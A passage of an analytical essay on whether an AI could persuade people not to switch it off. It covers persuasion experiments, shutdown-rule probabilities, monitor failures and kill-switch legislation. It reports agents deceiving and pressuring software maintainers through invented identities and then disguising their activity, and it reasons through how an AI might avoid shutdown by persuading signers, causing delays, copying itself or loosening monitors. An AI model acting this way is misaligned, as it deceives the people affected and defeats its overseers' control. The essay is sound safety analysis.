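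Persuading people to act also seems to work differently from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach, which is effective at changing opinions, was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The conversations changed opinions most among people who had not already supported the petition, but raised signing most among those who had.

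This makes it risky to infer from the debating results how an AI would fare with the person who controls the off switch, whose opinion matters only if it changes what she does. It also suggests that an engineer who already half wants to leave the system running may be much easier to persuade than one who has decided to shut it down.

### Costly acts, forewarned targets and long relationships

The largest sacrifice anyone made in these experiments was a few pounds or dollars. In the health experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, and talking to the AI made them no more likely to do so than reading the cards. Someone who left a dangerous AI on could lose her job or her life. Nobody can ethically run an experiment with those stakes, so evidence about high-stakes persuasion will probably remain limited.

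The participants were also volunteers with no training in resisting persuasion. Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not help much. In the GPT-4 debates, participants recognised the AI about three times in four, and those who thought they were facing an AI tended to agree with their opponent more. Catching the AI in a deception helps more. Liu and colleagues found that once quiz takers had seen through a wrong answer from Claude, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Seeing through a human persuader made no such difference. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. A switch-holder who starts out suspicious might be even harder to persuade, but these experiments did not include anyone whose job was to refuse.

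The conversations in these studies were also between strangers, and most lasted less than 15 minutes. An engineer in charge of switching off an AI, by contrast, may have worked with it every day for years and found it right nearly every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tens of millions of people report using AI companions, and calls for research on how people's relationships with AI will change as they interact with it more closely.

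## Whether persuasion is enough to stop a shutdown

Hinton's third premise is that an AI could get its way without a body, just by talking to people. His usual example is the attack on the US Capitol. On 6 January 2021, Donald Trump told a crowd near the White House that he had won the presidential election and urged them to march to the Capitol, where Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory. Thousands went and many broke in, while Trump returned to the White House. Hinton told One Decision that Trump had invaded the building "without ever going there".

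On that podcast, Hinton uses the example to support a broader claim, that a superintelligence could wipe people out by talking to them. In The Singju Post's transcript of the Jon Stewart interview, he uses it to support his remark about the man at the plug.

Trump had more than words, though. He was the president, and he had spent two months telling his supporters that the election was fraudulent. Many in the crowd had travelled to Washington because they already believed him. An AI asking a technician to leave it running would have no political office or movement behind it, although years of good service might earn it some trust.

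Mike Pence, the vice president who presided over the count, is a closer parallel to the person at the switch. Trump pressed him in private and in public to reject votes from several states. Trump's words moved thousands of people who agreed with him, but Pence, whose cooperation he most needed, refused despite four years of loyalty. Congress came back that evening and finished certifying the result before four in the morning.

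Hinton could reply that an AI would need less from people than Trump did. Trump wanted Pence to do something no vice president had done, whereas an AI facing shutdown would only need people to leave it on, as they did the day before. The crowd also delayed the count for nearly six hours, and a delay like that could be enough for an AI that was copying itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. A technician who would never agree to leave a dangerous AI running might still agree to wait for a second opinion. But a delay helps the AI only if it can use the time, and the one in January 2021 did not change the result.

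### Who holds the switch

Suppose five people control the off switch, and the AI has a 0.3 chance of persuading each of them not to use it, independently of the others. If any one of them can shut it down alone, the AI's chance of staying on is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If all five must agree to a shutdown, its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

| People who must agree to a shutdown | People the AI must persuade | AI's chance of staying on |
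|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 83% |

The rule for deciding on a shutdown can matter more than how persuasive the AI is. If all five people must agree to shut it down, training them well enough to halve the AI's chance of persuading each one would only lower its overall chance of preventing the shutdown from 83 to 56 percent. Letting a majority decide would lower it to 16 percent, even without the training.

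Developers have a reason not to let any one person shut the AI down alone, because people make mistakes. If five people could each do so, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing it wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 23 percent. That is a lot for a system that hospitals or banks depend on, so a company might well require several signatures. But each added signature makes a shutdown easier for the AI to prevent, since it has to persuade only one signer to refuse.

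The 0.2 percent figure also assumes that the five people decide independently. If the AI instead has a single argument, with a 30 percent chance of convincing everybody and otherwise convincing nobody, its chance of staying on is 30 percent under every rule in the table, and the other four people add no protection. The decisions could also be only partly linked. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of finding an argument that works on everyone, and otherwise a 22 percent chance of persuading each person separately. Each person is still persuaded about 30 percent of the time, but the AI's chance of persuading all five rises from 0.2 percent to about 10 percent.

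Real colleagues are unlikely to be independent. They have similar training and the same employer, and if the AI persuades the most senior of them, she may persuade the rest. A developer could reduce this problem by giving one of the switches to somebody outside the company who never talks to the AI.

Hinton would say that a 0.3 chance of persuading each person is far too low for a superintelligence. At 0.9, the AI would persuade all five people 59 percent of the time even if they decided independently, and at 0.99 it would do so 95 percent of the time. His stronger conclusion, that the switch is useless, requires a probability near 0.99. The weaker conclusion, that nobody should rely on the switch, holds at much lower probabilities, especially if several people have to agree to a shutdown.

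### Automatic shut-offs

The easiest thing for an AI to ask of people is to do nothing, but their inaction wouldn't prevent a shutdown that happens by default. OpenAI moved in this direction after July 2026, when its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now checks the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent that wanted to keep running would have to convince them within that time that the alarm was false. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe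 cases.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. If that authorisation expired regularly, an AI would have to keep persuading somebody to renew it.

Even an automated monitor depends on people, who decide what counts as dangerous and can turn it off after a week of false alarms. An AI could argue for a looser threshold months before anyone thought of shutting it down, when the request would seem harmless.

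The monitor also has to detect the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them every time. A shutdown that relies less on people also relies more on software, which raises Hinton's other objection to the big red button, that the AI might interfere with the mechanism.

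### Attempts on real people

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried something like Hinton's scenario as a role-play. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeepers were sure beforehand that they would not give in, but Yudkowsky persuaded the first two to release the AI. He later played three more games for larger sums of money and won one.

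These games are weak evidence. There were only five, Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, and the volunteers knew that nothing would happen if they let him out. Still, the gatekeeper's task was in one way easier than a switch-holder's, because he could win by refusing to act, whereas a switch-holder has to act to shut the AI down.

By 2026, AI agents were trying to influence strangers who had not consented. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

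In the most serious attempt, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It could not approve the code itself, so it looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

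Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this is a real case of an AI trying to get a person to act on its behalf. But the conditions were unusual. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The institute also can't tell to what extent the agent believed it was acting in the real world.

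The agents were trying to finish a hacking task, not to resist shutdown. When staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, they ended every run within an hour, and the institute describes no attempt by the agents to stop them. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. For three days nobody used the off switch because nobody knew there was a reason to, so the agents could keep running without persuading anyone.

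In February 2026, another agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, because he had rejected code it submitted. Shambaugh did not give in to the pressure. It is uncertain how far the agent's owner had encouraged the attack.

Both maintainers were used to rejecting code from strangers, so they resemble a trained switch-holder more closely than the volunteers in the persuasion experiments do. Their refusals are mildly encouraging, but they may make people seem harder to persuade than they are, since we are more likely to hear about a maintainer who caught an agent than about one who approved its code and never found out.

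### The kill-switch bills

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the model's developer decide whether to use it.

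Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy rejected that because another study could mean more delay. Neither man argued about whether anyone would use a kill switch.

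Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). This would help against a persuasive AI, because the government could still order a shutdown if the AI had won over its developer. But the developer's staff would presumably have to carry out the order, so the AI would get another chance to talk them out of it.

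Hinton was discussing legislation of this kind when he told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run. According to ZN.UA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*, his reason is still that the AI could persuade people not to use the switch. He thinks giving Homeland Security the final decision doesn't solve this.

Paul's objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still take up Kennedy's bill in the ordinary way. It has little time, because the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Before the clash, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to her sources, only a different bill, from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, stood a chance before 2027.

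### Maternal instincts

In May 2023 Hinton said, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Fortune, 2023). Since August 2025 his proposed solution has been to give AI maternal instincts.

A baby can't out-argue its mother or force her to do anything, but she finds its crying hard to ignore because evolution has made her care about the baby. In the version of this comparison that Hinton gave Fortune, AIs would be the mothers and people the babies. According to CNN (2026), he said at the 2026 Ai4 conference that developers must make AIs care more about people than about themselves, and that this might be possible "because we're still in control".

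Hinton assumes that a superintelligence will be able to talk people into almost anything, so his proposal is to give it motives that would keep it from using this ability to harm them. He admits that nobody knows how to do this. On One Decision he compared training an AI to raising a child, where rewards and punishments help but setting a good example matters most, and he complained that developers train chatbots on everything they can find, including the diaries of serial killers. Anthropic took a small step of the sort he has in mind by training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which made blackmail much rarer but did not end it. Hinton also thinks rival countries could work together on the problem, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war.

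Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and head of the start-up World Labs, rejected the idea when Hinton presented it in 2025. She told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. According to Egypt Independent, she criticised both "doomerism" and "total utopian talk" on a later panel with Hinton, and called AI a double-edged tool. Hinton would say that agents, unlike tools, form subgoals, so much of their disagreement is about whether AI is a tool or an agent.

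Li's point about agency is strong when applied to the off switch. Babies influence their mothers but don't control them. A mother feeds her baby when it cries, but she also takes scissors away from it, and she would not let it switch her off, because it would die without her. An AI with the same instincts might refuse to be shut down and sincerely tell people that this was for their own good. The off-switch game pointed to a similar danger, since an AI that is certain it knows what is best gains nothing by deferring to a person. Maternal instincts might keep people alive, but they would not restore people's ability to switch the AI off. Hinton would probably accept that, as he doesn't expect people to keep control of something much smarter than they are.

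### Does the argument undermine testing too?

Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models. He told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes (Ma). In an October 2026 interview, he argued that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do (summarised in Chinese in 虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). The same month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

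All of this relies on people whom an AI might persuade. An evaluator who can keep a model off the market is in a similar position to an engineer who can switch it off. If a superintelligence could talk the engineer out of pressing the button, it could presumably talk the evaluator into approving it, or behave well until she approved it. It might not need to persuade her itself, since the company that built it would already be arguing for its release.

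Testing does have some advantages over an emergency off switch. Under a drug-style rule, the model stays unreleased until somebody approves it, so persuading people to do nothing would not help it. Evaluators can also rely on measurements without asking the model for its opinion, and they add to the number of people who can raise the alarm. According to ZN.UA, Hinton told CNN that the public depends too heavily on whistleblowers, and that the Hugging Face attack came to light because OpenAI employees spoke up. To hide something, an AI would have to win over the evaluators and every potential whistleblower as well as the managers, so this case is closer to the top row of the table than the bottom.

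But a well-designed kill switch has some of the same advantages as tests. It can work by default, several people can share control of it, and it can stop today's models. Hinton can't consistently dismiss the switch because people are persuadable and then trust evaluators, who are people too. His qualification "in the long run" resolves the inconsistency if he applies it to both tests and switches. Both can work as long as AI is not much smarter than the people using them. He thinks that may not be long, and in the October interview he said there were perhaps one or two years left to prepare.

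Developers can test a model for bad motives before it is in a position to act on them, which they cannot do with an off switch. Hinton's own remedy, giving an AI maternal instincts, depends on such testing. Developers would have to check that the AI really cared about people and had not just learned to say so, before it was clever enough to fool them.
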